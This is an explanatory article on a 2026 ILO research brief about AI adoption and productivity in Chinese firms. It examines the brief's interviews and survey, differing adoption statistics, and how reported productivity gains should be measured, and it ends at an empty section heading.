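# The 2026 ILO study of AI and productivity in Chinese enterprises

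## What the ILO studied and what it reported

In September 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work and employment, published a research brief on artificial intelligence (AI) in Chinese companies. Its Chinese title, 《中国企业的人工智能应用》, means "Artificial intelligence applications in Chinese enterprises". The brief reportedly found that AI raises productivity, mainly through hybrid workflows, in which AI does some steps and people do, direct or check the others. It also raised concerns about jobs and skills.

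A research brief is one of the ILO's shorter formats, and it doesn't set rules or commit governments to anything. Two earlier briefs on AI used other methods. *How and when will AI impact the economy* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which is 11 pages long, introduced a framework for estimating when and how AI will affect China's economy, starting from how far machines could take over different job tasks. *The impact of GenAI on jobs and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues) reviewed existing experiments and company data, and concluded that the productivity gains can be substantial but are uneven across tasks, workers and organisations. For the brief on Chinese enterprises, the researchers questioned companies and workers.

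Its first author is Ekkehard Ernst, the ILO's chief macroeconomist and a co-author of both earlier briefs. He worked with a team from Renmin University of China, in Beijing. In December 2025 he told Yicai Global, in *AI's Impact on Jobs Is Overstated, ILO Chief Economist Says*, that new technologies usually take a long time to affect employment, and that this was one reason labour-market and productivity data did not yet show significant changes. But in Yang's *AI 'collusion' forcing down wages a bigger threat than job-stealing robots*, he said the danger to watch was "algorithmic collusion", which could quietly erode wages and workplace safety.

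The fullest press account of the new study is *国际劳工组织首席经济学家答一财* ("The ILO's chief economist answers Yicai"), an interview with Ernst by Chen Xiyu (陈玺宇, 2026) that the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai published on 29 September. According to Chen, the researchers conducted in-depth interviews at 21 Chinese enterprises and surveyed 1,591 working people. The sample covered manufacturing, finance, business services and other sectors. The smallest company was a start-up with 8 staff, and the largest was an insurance group with 270,000.

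### The technology and the policy behind it

Discussions of Chinese workplaces often involve two kinds of AI. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content on request. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task with limited human direction. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) of 20 October, for example, described more than ten factory agents that the company Black Lake Technologies displayed at a Shanghai trade fair that month. The agents handle quotation, engineering, scheduling and order tracking, and they share information about each order so that later plans can change when conditions do. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) cited a survey by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG in which 81 percent of the Chinese enterprises surveyed had deployed agents in their technology or IT functions, compared with 69 percent of the global sample.

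A lot of industrial AI belongs to neither kind. For example, the power company in Tai'an, in Shandong province, uses image recognition to look for 12 types of defect in drone photographs of its transmission lines. The title of the ILO's brief covers AI in general, so its findings about "AI" may concern any of these types.

The Chinese government launched AI Plus, its policy of spreading AI through the economy, in 2024. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reported on 10 November that provinces and businesses have stepped up work since the launch on AI tools for particular industries, including mining, ports and logistics.

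### The findings, and how they reached the press

The study found that AI raises productivity, chiefly where people keep an important part in the work. Ernst told Chen his impression was that Chinese companies use AI more strategically than companies in most other countries, because more of them have moved past using it for single tasks or redesigning workflows and have begun to think about changing their business model. Some companies reported large gains on particular tasks, but most have no systematic way of evaluating what AI does for them. Ernst said the same was true in other countries where the ILO had done similar surveys. He saw no marked rise in overall unemployment, but he expected trouble for young people because AI most easily takes over many of the tasks in junior and entry-level jobs.

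This account relies on the interview with Ernst and on press reports. These sources do not include figures for the hybrid-workflow finding or the survey's percentages, so the number of companies the finding describes and the size of the effect are unknown here. Ernst is the study's first author, so the interview also reflects his own reading of the results and his choice of what to stress.

Details also change as a story passes between newsrooms or languages. On 10 November, Xinhua, China's state news agency, wrote in English that the ILO study had found that some Chinese manufacturers "reported" gains in production efficiency of 20 to 30 percent. Three days later, its Korean service published a shorter version, *대기업 3분의 1 이상 도입...中 제조업에 부는 AI 바람* (2026), in which the ILO itself reports the 20 to 30 percent improvement. This presents the manufacturers' own claim as a UN agency's finding.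 The articles also differ on the drone inspections in Shandong. The English version calls them "six times more efficient", while the Korean version says their efficiency rose sevenfold. The changes may not be deliberate, but someone who read only the Korean article would think the evidence was stronger than it is.

### What 21 interviews can show

An in-depth interview can show who wanted a change at a company, what went wrong and who now checks the output, while a tick-box questionnaire may show little more than that the company uses AI. Xinhua reported this kind of detail about a mould factory in Qingdao, though nothing indicates that the factory was among the ILO's 21. The company, Qingdao Ruilijie Metal, wanted AI to write the instructions for the machines that make its precision moulds. Eighty people spent a year collecting, cleaning and standardising technical drawings, because engineers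 draw in different ways. When the system went into use in July, it produced a component 0.2 millimetres too large because it had relied on a three-dimensional drawing without checking it against the two-dimensional plan. Engineers then added an automatic check.

Interviews can also establish that something is possible, since one company is enough, but they are poor at establishing how common it is. Suppose researchers pick 21 firms at random and find a certain practice in none of them. If a share *p* of all firms has the practice, each firm picked has a 1 − *p* chance of lacking it, and the chance that all 21 lack it is (1 − *p*)²¹. Statisticians conventionally rule out a value of *p* if it would give the observed result a probability below one in twenty. Setting (1 − *p*)²¹ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.13, so up to about 13 percent of all firms could still have the practice.

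In November 2026, the recruitment platform Zhaopin and Peking University's National School of Development released a study of employment relations. Xinhua reported that 13.4 percent of enterprises in the study had put "digital employees", meaning AI systems that a firm treats as staff, on their formal headcount and set performance indicators for them. If that share held for Chinese firms in general, a random sample of 21 would still have about a one in twenty chance of containing no such company.

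The calculation also makes the ILO's sample look better than it is, because the 21 firms are almost certainly not a random sample. Chen does not report how the team chose them, but they include one with 270,000 employees. China has tens of millions of companies, nearly all of them small, so a random sample of 21 would be very unlikely to include one that large. The researchers probably picked companies for variety, or took those that would let them in. Most interview research works this way, and variety helps when the aim is to learn what forms AI use can take. But if five of the 21 firms did something, it would not follow that about a quarter of Chinese firms do it.

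### What 1,591 answers can show

A questionnaire gives up depth for numbers. With 1,591 respondents the team can count how many use AI, compare older staff with younger or banks with factories, and see which experiences go together. How precise are such counts? For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The margin of error is widest when responses split evenly, at *p* = 0.5. With *n* = 1,591, the standard error is then about 1.25 percentage points and the margin of error about 2.5. If half of the respondents reported that AI saved them time, the true share would most likely lie between 47.5 and 52.5 percent.

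All of this assumes that chance alone decided who was asked and who answered. Otherwise there can be selection bias, which is error that arises when the people or firms in a study differ systematically from those they are supposed to represent. In a hypothetical survey about AI sent to 1,000 employees, 400 use AI every week and 600 do not. The topic interests the users, and 30 percent of them reply, compared with 10 percent of the others. A researcher who counts the 120 replies from users and 60 from non-users would conclude that 67 percent of employees use AI weekly, when the true share is 40 percent. If the researcher collected 1,591 replies in the same way, the margin of error would be a little over 2 points, but the estimate would still be off by 27 points.

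Surveys of Chinese AI use from late 2026 produced very different figures. Xinhua reported on 20 October that, according to the industry ministry, more than 30 percent of manufacturers "above designated size" (in practice, those with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan) had adopted AI by the middle of the year. Six weeks later the recruitment company 51job put the share of firms using AI at nearly 95 percent, according to an article in The Paper (澎湃新闻), *前程无忧：近九成五企业已引入AI，超半数拟增加AI投入，近三成尚无法判断应用效果* (2026). In another survey, by Zhaopin and several universities, 97.5 percent of the professionals surveyed used AI tools at least once a week.

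Part of the gap arises because the surveys define AI use differently. 51job's total includes firms where a few employees are trying AI out for themselves, the stage that 47.61 percent of small and medium-sized firms and 24.73 percent of large ones had reached. The surveys also cover different groups. The ministry's figure covers only manufacturers, 51job's covers firms that answered a recruitment company's questions about AI, and Zhaopin's covers "professionals", a group that presumably includes few assembly-line workers. The figures may all be accurate for their own respondents, but none of them represents China as a whole.

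Chen gives the number of respondents to the ILO's questionnaire and their sectors, but not how they were recruited. If the link went out through employers that already used AI, or through professional networks, the sample would over-represent people who know the technology and perhaps like it. It is also unclear whether the respondents worked at the same 21 companies. If they did, the survey would be less precise, even if the team had picked staff at random within each firm, because colleagues share software, managers and training and so tend to give similar answers. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of respondents per firm and *ρ* measures how alike colleagues' answers are. With 1,591 people spread evenly over 21 firms, *m* is about 76. Even a small *ρ* of 0.05 would reduce the survey's precision to that of about 335 independent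 answers and increase the margin of error from 2.5 percentage points to more than 5.

### Why neither half can establish cause

Saying that AI raises productivity means that a company is more productive because of AI than it would have been without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers estimate it using a comparison group of similar firms, teams or workers who did not receive the technology over the same period. Ideally, chance decides who receives it, so that the two groups don't differ in other important ways. The press accounts of the ILO's study don't mention a comparison group.

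A link between AI use and productivity could have other explanations. A company that buys AI may have hired new managers in the same year, or had a run of good orders. Productive firms also have more money to spend on AI, so the two would go together even if AI had no effect. Questionnaires have the same problem. If employees who use AI report getting more done, AI may have helped them, or the more energetic employees may have been the first to try it. Interviews can provide slightly better evidence, because a manager can explain step by step how the new system saved time, and a detailed, plausible account is some evidence that it did, although a manager who chose the system has reasons to think well of it.

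The Qingdao factory shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of AI. Its director told Xinhua that the system had shortened the development of new orders by about a week, reduced defects and saved more than 3 million yuan a year. But before the AI wrote any instructions, 80 people had spent a year organising and standardising the company's drawings, which would probably have prevented some defects and delays even without AI. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to compare the factory with another mould factory that organised its drawings in the same way but did not use the system. The system's developers, who had it running at four mouldmakers in November, hoped to reach 100 small and medium-sized firms by the end of 2026. The rollout could provide that comparison if firms still waiting for the system kept the same records as those already using it.

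## What counts as AI adoption

The ILO's researchers sorted companies' AI use into three levels, which Chen sets out in the interview with Ernst. At the lowest level, workers use AI tools for particular tasks, such as tidying emails with a chatbot. At the middle level, the firm redesigns a workflow (the series of steps that gets a piece of work done) around AI. At the highest level, AI changes how the firm creates value, which Ernst also calls changing the business model.

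If a travel agency's staff use AI to draft replies to customers, they are using it for a task. If AI reads every request, proposes an itinerary and passes it to a person only when the trip is expensive or unusual, the agency has redesigned a workflow. If the agency then stops selling trips and rents its planning system to hotels, it has changed its business model.

The Boston Consulting Group's *AI at Work* (2025), a survey report on the Asia-Pacific region, distinguishes companies that "deploy" AI in everyday tasks, "reshape" critical functions, or "invent" new business models. These categories are close enough to the ILO's levels to allow comparison.

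### Access, frequency and spending

Many surveys use measures that are easier to collect than the depth of adoption, such as whether staff have AI tools, how often they use them or how much the firm spends on AI.

A firm can buy AI licences that nobody uses, and workers can use AI that their firm never bought. In a BCG survey, 58 percent of respondents said they would use generative AI on their own if their employer did not provide or support it. If a firm had many such workers, AI would be doing a lot of its tasks even though management had never decided to adopt it.

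Surveys differ on whether people in China are still using AI more often. BCG defines regular users as people who use AI at least several times a week. TMTPost's *波士顿咨询报告：中国是亚太地区AI应用最广泛的市场之一* (2026), a short Chinese news item on BCG's latest survey, reports that 87 percent of Chinese respondents were regular users in 2025 and 88 percent in 2026. Xinhua reported that in Zhaopin's survey, the share using AI at least weekly rose by 19.3 percentage points from 2025 to 2026. Neither result is strong evidence of whether companies have integrated AI more deeply into their work. A firm can redesign a workflow without anyone opening an AI tool more often, and use might even fall if software starts to handle requests that employees used to type in.

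Capital spending is also a poor guide to AI adoption. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied the companies in an index of about 500 large US-listed firms from 2016 to 2025. They found no clear relationship between how deeply a firm had adopted AI and its capital expenditure as a share of revenue. They suggest this is because most firms rent AI through cloud services instead of building their own data centres. A few technology companies do spend heavily. Amazon, for example, signalled about $200 billion of capital expenditure for 2026.

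### Placing five businesses on the scale

The brief's best examples of business change are two companies that Chen says show signs of moving towards the highest level.

One is a talent-management firm that rebuilt its entire recruitment business on AI. Junior consultants there can now do work that used to need mid-level or senior staff, and some international projects have become feasible. Giving juniors harder work changes the firm's workflow, but the international projects are better evidence of a changed business because they give the firm something new to sell, although clients presumably still pay it to find people.

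The other is an education technology company that runs AI study rooms and has sharply cut its operating costs and prices. Selling the same service at a lower price would not be a new business model. The case for the highest level is stronger if parents used to pay mainly for a teacher's time and now pay for a room and software. Chen does not report what the company sold before, so it is hard to be sure.

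Three more cases come from Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026). Nothing indicates that the ILO studied any of them.

The telecommunications company ZTE has more than 80 AI agents at its manufacturing base in Nanjing, where the warehouse has over 100,000 storage locations. Several agents together decide which box goes to which point on the production line, and when. At night, another agent reads the next day's orders, works out which materials the lines will need most, and has them moved closer before the morning shift. ZTE's vice president said the distance travelled each month to collect materials had fallen from more than 400,000 metres to about 160,000. This is a fairly clear case of a redesigned workflow, because the agents have changed the order and timing of the work. Nothing in the account suggests that ZTE sells different products or makes money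 differently as a result.

Wang Guoyin, an employee at the dairy producer Mengniu with no programming background, used Tencent's WorkBuddy platform to build a tool for diagnosing sick cattle. He drew on veterinary literature and his own experience on farms. When farm workers report symptoms such as poor appetite, a temperature of 39.5°C or falling milk production, the tool asks follow-up questions and suggests a diagnosis. According to Mengniu, assessing a case at one farm used to take about a day and a half and now takes two hours. That saving is probably too large to come from faster thinking alone, and much of the original time may have been spent waiting for someone with the right knowledge. If farm workers now act on the tool's suggestions without waiting, AI has changed the workflow as well as the single task of diagnosis. Classifying the case properly would require knowing who decides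 on treatment and when a vet gets involved.

The cap business is even harder to classify. Zhang Qianchao, a 29-year-old in Hangzhou, used around 80 AI agents to set up a cross-border online shop for custom baseball caps, and Xinhua mentions no human staff besides him. He was new to the trade and took two months to build a workflow that runs from choosing products to delivering them overseas. The shop can generate more than 2,000 new designs a month and has had orders from Europe and the United States.

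The ILO's levels describe how far a firm has moved from its old way of working, which makes Zhang's shop hard to classify because it never had one. Workflow redesign is the safer classification, since selling custom caps online is a familiar business model. One person probably could not have run the shop without AI, and a business that AI makes possible seems to belong at the highest level, but reading the levels that generously could put almost any start-up there. The number of agents doesn't help to decide, because Zhang has about as many as ZTE's base in Nanjing.

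Part of the difficulty is that the levels apply to whole firms, while a firm may use AI in dozens of ways. ZTE's office staff may well use chatbots for emails while its warehouse runs on agents. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, proposes classifying each application separately, by how new it is, whether the firm built or bought it, what type of AI it uses and what it is for. He adopts an older term, "co-invention", for a firm's new use of technology that it did not develop. Mengniu's tool could count as co-invention if no other dairy company already had one. Of the 44 firm-level studies he reviewed, only four recorded what the AI was for. Unlike the ILO's levels, however, his scheme doesn't capture how much the company has changed around an application.

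### Why the Chinese figures differ so much

Four statistics on Chinese adoption, all from Xinhua's reports, range from just over 30 percent to 97.5 percent.

| Figure | Unit | Population | What counts as adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30% | Firms | Manufacturers above designated size, first half of 2026 (industry ministry) | Having adopted AI technologies |
| 40.3% | Firms | Chinese enterprises, first half of 2026 (Shaqiu, a research organisation) | Using AI agents |
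| 81% | Firms | Chinese enterprises in a KPMG survey, published October 2026 | Having deployed agents in technology or IT functions |
| 97.5% | People | Professionals in a survey by Zhaopin, Peking University and others, released November 2026 | Using AI tools at least once a week |

The share of firms that have adopted AI can be very different from the share of employees who work for those firms. For example, an economy might have 10 large firms with 1,000 employees each and 90 small firms with 10 each. If only the large firms adopt AI, 10 percent of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 92 percent of all employees.

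A loose definition that counts any firm with at least one AI user as an adopter also favours large firms. Suppose every employee has a 10 percent chance of using AI, independently of colleagues. A firm with 50 employees then has a more than 99 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of counting as an adopter, compared with about 41 percent for a firm with five.

In Zhaopin's survey, 97.5 percent of respondents used AI at least once a week, counting conversational models, agents and companies' internal AI systems. According to Xinhua, 47.8 percent used it daily. Neither figure measures whether employers have redesigned anything.

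The adoption rate for agents depends heavily on whether trials count. In BCG's 2025 survey, 13 percent of Asia-Pacific respondents said their company had integrated agents into workflows, and another 64 percent said it was using them experimentally, in pilots or under human supervision. The rate was therefore 13 percent or 77 percent, depending on whether the second group is included. Shaqiu's figure has more than doubled from 17.3 percent at the end of 2024, according to Xinhua, but without a definition of "using" it is unclear how many of those firms were still experimenting.

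KPMG found that 69 percent of its global sample had "deployed" agents in IT. A survey by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026 asked about "scaling" agents instead. Only 12 percent of its 1,719 respondents reported doing so in IT, and 3 percent in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The samples differ, but the wording probably explains a good part of the gap.

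The previous quarter's edition of KPMG's survey, *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), drew on 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories. If they were spread evenly, each country would have about 107 respondents, and a figure like China's 81 percent would have a margin of error of around 7 percentage points. Senior leaders may know that their company has deployed agents without knowing how many people use them.

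The United States has the same problem with definitions. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in producing goods and services, and 10 percent said yes in the last survey with that wording. It then began asking about use in any business function. Yu and colleagues report that the share was 19.8 percent by late April 2026. Some of the increase was real, since the old measure had risen by 4 percentage points in its final year. But Castellacci cites research in which the narrower question produced a figure of 7 percent and the broader question produced 17 percent.

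These choices also affect policy. Under AI Plus, the Chinese government wants the adoption rate of applications such as agents and "next-generation smart terminals" to exceed 90 percent by 2030. If owning a device with AI in it counts as adoption, China could reach the target even if few companies change how they work.

### Are Chinese companies further ahead?

Ernst's impression was that more companies in China than elsewhere have begun to consider a new business model, while firms in most countries remain at one of the two lower levels. This impression has some basis, because the ILO has carried out similar surveys elsewhere, but Chen's article doesn't include the number of firms at each level in any country. The claim is also modest, because a firm that has begun to consider a new business model may never adopt one.

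By contrast, BCG found in late 2025 that most Chinese companies were still deploying AI tools and only a small number had begun to redesign workflows or adjust job roles, China Daily reported. The consultancy Accenture reported in its *China Digital Transformation Index* that over 60 percent of Chinese companies had AI tools in their workflows, but it likewise described adoption as still largely a matter of using tools. Its newer *2026埃森哲中国企业数字化转型指数* (2026) recorded the largest annual rise in the index in recent years but still found that very few companies had entered what Accenture calls the "leap" stage.

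Ernst and the consultants could all be right. Managers may be discussing a new business model while most of their staff use AI only to write and search. BCG's survey, from July 2025, is also nearly a year older than much of the 2026 evidence, which is a long time in this field. BCG and Accenture sell advice on transforming companies, so they have a commercial reason to find that companies have not transformed enough.

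BCG's regional figures fit Ernst's account better than BCG's conclusion about China does. Across Asia-Pacific, 43 percent fell under "deploy", 34 percent under "reshape" and 23 percent under "invent". For the companies BCG considers global leaders in AI, the split was 30, 51 and 19. The region was therefore behind the leaders in redesigning workflows but slightly ahead in inventing new business models, which is roughly the pattern Ernst describes for China. The comparison is weak, though, because the two sets of figures come from different surveys, and BCG presents them as shares of AI budgets even though the question printed with the chart asks how organisations are implementing AI. BCG also gives no separate split for China.

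PwC's *乘智而上，向新而行* (2026), the Chinese edition of a study of 1,217 companies worldwide, also supports Ernst. PwC scored each company on how well it was set up to use AI, and concluded that Chinese companies were approaching the level of the leading firms. This suggests that Chinese firms are doing more than handing out AI tools, though a high score doesn't mean that a firm has changed its business model.

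Evidence from the United States fits the other half of Ernst's claim, that few firms elsewhere have adopted AI deeply. Yu and colleagues had a language model score the passages about AI in companies' annual filings with the US financial regulator, from 1 (no evidence of current adoption) to 5 (AI at the core of strategy and financial performance). In 2025, 11 percent of the firms scored 5 and another 10 percent scored 4 (AI used in production with an expected financial return). About two-thirds of the firms that scored 5 were technology companies, and none were banks or insurers.

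The scale measures something slightly different from the ILO's. Meta, for example, scores 5 because AI ranks its content, helps advertisers and speeds up product development, but it still makes its money from advertising. A company only considering a new business model might also leave the idea out of its filings. Scoring the annual reports of large Chinese companies on the same scale would be a fairer test.

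Simpler measures show at most a small Chinese lead. In BCG's surveys, regular use in 2025 was 87 percent in China and 72 percent globally. In 2026 China's figure was 88 percent, only 4 points above the 84 percent worldwide reported in Salivio's *Singapore workers lack AI strategy clarity, BCG finds* (2026). Employees elsewhere also report changes that go beyond new tools. In Thailand, 80 percent told BCG that their organisation was using AI to redesign workflows end to end, and 44 percent that it was creating new business models, according to newswit's *BCG เผยพนักงานไทย 81% ใช้ AI เป็นประจำ* (2026). But only 18 percent of the Thai employees clearly understood their organisation's AI strategy, so their answers about business models may not be very reliable.

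Even if Chinese companies use AI more strategically, as Ernst believes, their employees often don't know what the strategy is. China Daily reported that only 18 percent of frontline staff in China said their leaders had given them clear guidance on using AI. A year later, BCG's *For Asia-Pacific, Strategic Clarity Is the Key to Value* (2026) found a similar problem across the region, where 20 percent of employees had strong strategic clarity about AI.

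Ernst suggested that Chinese firms might be ahead because of larger investment and the government's Digital China strategy, a national programme for spreading digital technology through the economy and public services. He thought the strategy helped companies coordinate and anticipate future developments. Chen writes that the brief supports this explanation.

Some evidence supports the investment argument. In an Accenture survey of 200 executives, about 57 percent of firms planned to fund AI from new budgets, according to Yicai Global's *Most Chinese Firms Are Willing to Hike AI Investment, Accenture Survey Says* (2026). But the survey measured plans and had no foreign comparison, and the American study found no link between capital expenditure and deeper adoption. Spending on training, data and reorganising work might matter more, and much of it would not count as capital expenditure.

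The effect of Digital China is harder to test because the strategy covers the whole country, leaving no unaffected Chinese firms for comparison. It could also influence what managers tell researchers, since they have good reason to describe their companies' plans as ambitious when the government promotes AI as national policy. Competition is another possible cause. Accenture names rising cost pressure as one of the forces pushing Chinese companies to adapt, and a company that has to keep cutting prices may rethink its business model regardless of government strategy.

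## What counts as a productivity gain

Ernst told Chen that, if history is any guide, the real gains will come from companies that change their business model. Testing that would require a measure of the gains, but the figures reported in the press measure several different things: items handled per day, days taken to hire someone, operating costs, prices and "production efficiency". Any of these could reflect a rise in productivity, but none measures productivity as economists usually define it.

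### Five measures

Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. Economists usually measure output as value added, which is what a firm earns from sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. Throughput is the number of items a team handles in a given time, whatever their value or quality. Turnaround time is how long one item takes from start to finish, including waiting time. Unit cost is total cost divided by the number of items.

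Suppose an office of ten people, each working eight hours a day, closes 200 insurance claims a day. It earns 100 yuan per claim, spends 20 yuan per claim on rent, software and other purchases, and pays its staff 60 yuan an hour. Its throughput is 200 claims a day. Its value added is 80 yuan per claim, or 16,000 yuan a day, so its labour productivity is 200 yuan per hour. Its unit cost is 44 yuan, made up of 20 yuan in purchases and 24 yuan in wages.

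Turnaround time depends on the backlog. In a steady state, the number of open items equals throughput multiplied by turnaround time, a result known as Little's law. If a claims office has 1,000 open claims and closes 200 a day, a claim takes five days on average. If the office reduces the backlog to 200, customers wait one day instead of five. The staff still close 200 claims a day in the same hours, so labour productivity and unit cost do not change.

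Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labour and capital together. In the standard model,

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*),

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and software, *L* is labour, and *α* is the weight on capital, often taken to be about a third. *A* is TFP. A firm that doubles the equipment of every employee should get about 26 percent more output per hour in this model (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26) even if *A* stays the same. Labour productivity has risen, but only because the firm paid for more equipment.

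The choice of measure can change a headline figure a lot. The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?*, an older ten-year forecast of AI's effects, estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. Both ranges describe the same effect, but the second is higher because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital per worker. If capital grows as fast as output, labour productivity growth in the model above equals TFP growth divided by (1 − *α*). With *α* at a third, this multiplies TFP growth by 1.5, turning 0.25–0.6 into roughly 0.4–0.9.

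### The study's figures

The first four figures below come from Chen, and the last is from Xinhua's *China has a job for AI* (2026).

| Company | Reported change | Kind of measure | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer with 300 customer service staff | 6,000 to 15,000 items a day | Throughput | +150% |
| An insurance group | 30 to 13 days to hire someone | Turnaround time | −57% |
| An education technology company | Lower operating costs | Cost | −80% |
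| The same education company | Lower price | Price | −50% |
| Some manufacturers | Higher "production efficiency" | Undefined | +20% to 30% |

The insurer's figure comes closest to labour productivity. If the insurer had 300 service staff in both periods and they worked the same hours, each went from handling 20 items a day to 50. In an eight-hour day, that is a fall from 24 minutes per item to just under 10. The insurer could advertise this as either "150 percent more items" or "60 percent less time per item". Cutting the time per item by a share *s* raises the number of items per hour by *s*/(1 − *s*), so percentages for time and output must be converted before they can be compared.

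The source of the extra 9,000 items a day is less clear. Customers decide how often they contact an insurer, and faster processing doesn't increase the number of accidents they have. The company may have had a backlog, gained customers, taken over work that a contractor used to do, or made it so easy to ask questions that people ask more of them. Taking work back from a contractor would save the insurer the contractor's fees, while answering many more small questions might be worth very little to it. An insurer also earns its income from premiums, so handling two and a half times as many items doesn't mean that its value added has risen in proportion. If the volume had stayed at 6,000 items a day, 120 people could have handled it at the new rate.

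The insurance group's hiring time fell by 57 percent, but this figure doesn't measure hours worked. Suppose a recruiter spends ten hours on each vacancy, reading applications, interviewing and doing paperwork, and the rest of the 30 days is spent waiting for managers and candidates to reply. Software that sorts applications overnight and books interviews could remove most of the waiting and still leave the recruiter with nearly ten hours of work. The group would still benefit, because each new employee would start 17 days sooner and, by Little's law, an employer that fills ten posts a day would have 130 vacancies open at any time instead of 300. The gain would go to the departments that had been short of staff, and only if the people hired were as good as before.

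"Production efficiency" is the hardest of the figures to interpret, because it could mean parts per hour of work, parts per machine, or the share of parts without defects. If AI keeps a factory's machines running longer and the same staff produce 25 percent more in the same hours, labour productivity has risen by about 25 percent, but if the factory needed an extra shift to run the machines, labour productivity may hardly have risen. The figure also covers only "some" manufacturers, and Xinhua does not report how many, or what happened at the others.

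The "six times more efficient" drone inspections in Shandong have the same problem. If "efficient" means photographs examined per hour, that would be a large rise in throughput. Xinhua reported that the system helped the power company find and deal with 31 potential hazards this year. But judging the quality of the inspections would also require knowing how many hazards inspectors used to find on the same lines and how many the system misses.

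### A company that cuts its costs and its price

The education technology company is the most instructive case because its productivity rises by some measures and falls by others. Chen reports only percentages, so this example assumes a starting price of 100 yuan per lesson and a starting operating cost of 80 yuan.

| Per lesson | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | 80 yuan | 16 yuan | −80% |
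| Price, and so revenue | 100 yuan | 50 yuan | −50% |
| Operating profit | 20 yuan | 34 yuan | +70% |
| Lessons per 1,000 yuan of cost | 12.5 | 62.5 | Fivefold |

An 80 percent cut in the cost per lesson raises output per unit of cost fivefold, whatever the starting cost. Revenue per lesson halves, so the company would have to sell twice as many lessons to earn the same total revenue.

Whether profit rises depends on the assumed original cost. If that cost was *c* yuan per lesson, profit per lesson goes from 100 − *c* to 50 − 0.2*c*, which is an increase only if *c* was above 62.5. If a company had been spending 40 yuan per lesson, its profit would fall from 60 yuan to 42, even with the same 80% cut in costs.

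Labour productivity depends on the staff time each lesson takes, which Chen does not report. Because the price has halved, revenue per staff hour rises only if that time falls by more than half. Suppose each lesson used to take half an hour. If it now takes three minutes, revenue per staff hour rises from 200 yuan to 1,000. If it takes 18 minutes, revenue per staff hour falls to about 167 yuan, even though each employee is delivering more lessons.

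National statisticians avoid this result by measuring output at constant prices. A lesson that costs half as much still counts as one lesson, so any fall in staff time per lesson counts as a gain. But they must also decide whether an hour in an AI study room is the same product as what the company sold before. The lower price mostly reflects a worse product if pupils learn half as much, but if they learn just as much, parents get the same education for half the money, which is a real productivity gain that revenue figures would hide. Exam results for similar pupils before and after the change would help to settle this.

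It also matters whether the 80 percent refers to the cost per pupil or to the company's total operating costs. If a company lost half its pupils, some of its total costs would fall even without AI.

### What else to check

A gain in speed does not always come with a gain in quality. Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, summarised ten randomised trials on fairly simple tasks such as writing and classifying images. People with AI were consistently faster, typically by 20 to 55 percent, but the results for quality were mixed, which the brief defines as fewer than 60 percent of the studies reporting on quality agreeing on the direction of the effect. In four trials on complex tasks, such as legal writing and consulting, people with AI were 12 to 65 percent faster and the quality was mostly better. The brief also warns that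 some of the gain in speed may come from workers pasting in AI output with little change.

At the insurer, poor quality would probably show up as rework, when customers come back because the first answer didn't solve their problem. Suppose that 10 percent of the items used to be repeat contacts of this kind and 30 percent are now. The number of problems the staff resolve each day would then have risen from 5,400 to 10,500, or by 94 percent. A simple count of items would show a 150 percent increase because it would include failed answers as output.

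The mix of cases matters too. If the 9,000 extra items were all quick questions that took a tenth of the effort of an ordinary item, weighted output would rise by only 15 percent. Item counts can also understate a gain. If AI handles the easy cases by itself and staff get the rest, each person may complete fewer items even though the department as a whole gets more done. Merola and colleagues describe a telemarketing experiment in which AI found potential customers and people did the persuading. Higher-skilled agents performed better, but less skilled ones could end up worse off because a larger share of their calls were difficult.

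New work may also appear outside the team being measured. If the insurer employed another 60 people to maintain the system and check its answers, the 15,000 items should be divided among 360 people, which gives about 42 each, a rise of 108 percent. Including the hypothetical rework as well would reduce the gain to 62 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a gain of 150 percent could shrink by more than half even if every count were accurate.

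The cost of running AI belongs in any calculation of its productivity gains. At ZTE's base in Nanjing, the supply chain operations alone use more than 9 billion tokens a day, according to Xinhua. A token is a word or piece of a word, and AI providers commonly charge by the number that a model reads and writes. At an assumed price of 1 yuan per million tokens, the base would spend about 3.3 million yuan a year, and at 10 yuan about 33 million. ZTE's best-known result is a 60 percent fall in the distance travelled to collect materials. If that figure covers the whole warehouse, the fall amounts to 240 kilometres a month, which one person could walk in about 48 hours. Shuttle vehicles do much of the moving, so the shorter distance may save very little working time, and distance is a poor measure of productivity here. The tokens are also used for other work, and the main benefit may be that production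 lines spend less time waiting for parts.

The cost of preparation is easy to leave out because it comes before the period that a company reports on. The Qingdao mould factory's system saves more than 3 million yuan a year, but an 80-person team first spent a year on the data. If the team worked on it full time and cost an assumed 100,000 yuan per person, the preparation cost 8 million yuan, and one factory would need more than two and a half years of savings to recover it. The cost would fall to 2 million yuan each if shared by the four mouldmakers that used the system in November, and to 80,000 yuan each if shared by the 100 firms that its developers hoped to reach. The same technology could therefore look like a slow or an excellent investment, depending on how many firms share the preparation.

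Finally, the size of a gain depends on the baseline period a company chooses. Chen gives no dates for either insurance case. Companies may be more likely to buy AI after a bad spell, in which case some of the improvement would have come anyway. If hiring at the insurance group normally took 22 days and the 30-day figure came from an unusually slow quarter, the reduction from that normal level would be 41 percent instead of 57.

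### Why companies struggle to measure their gains

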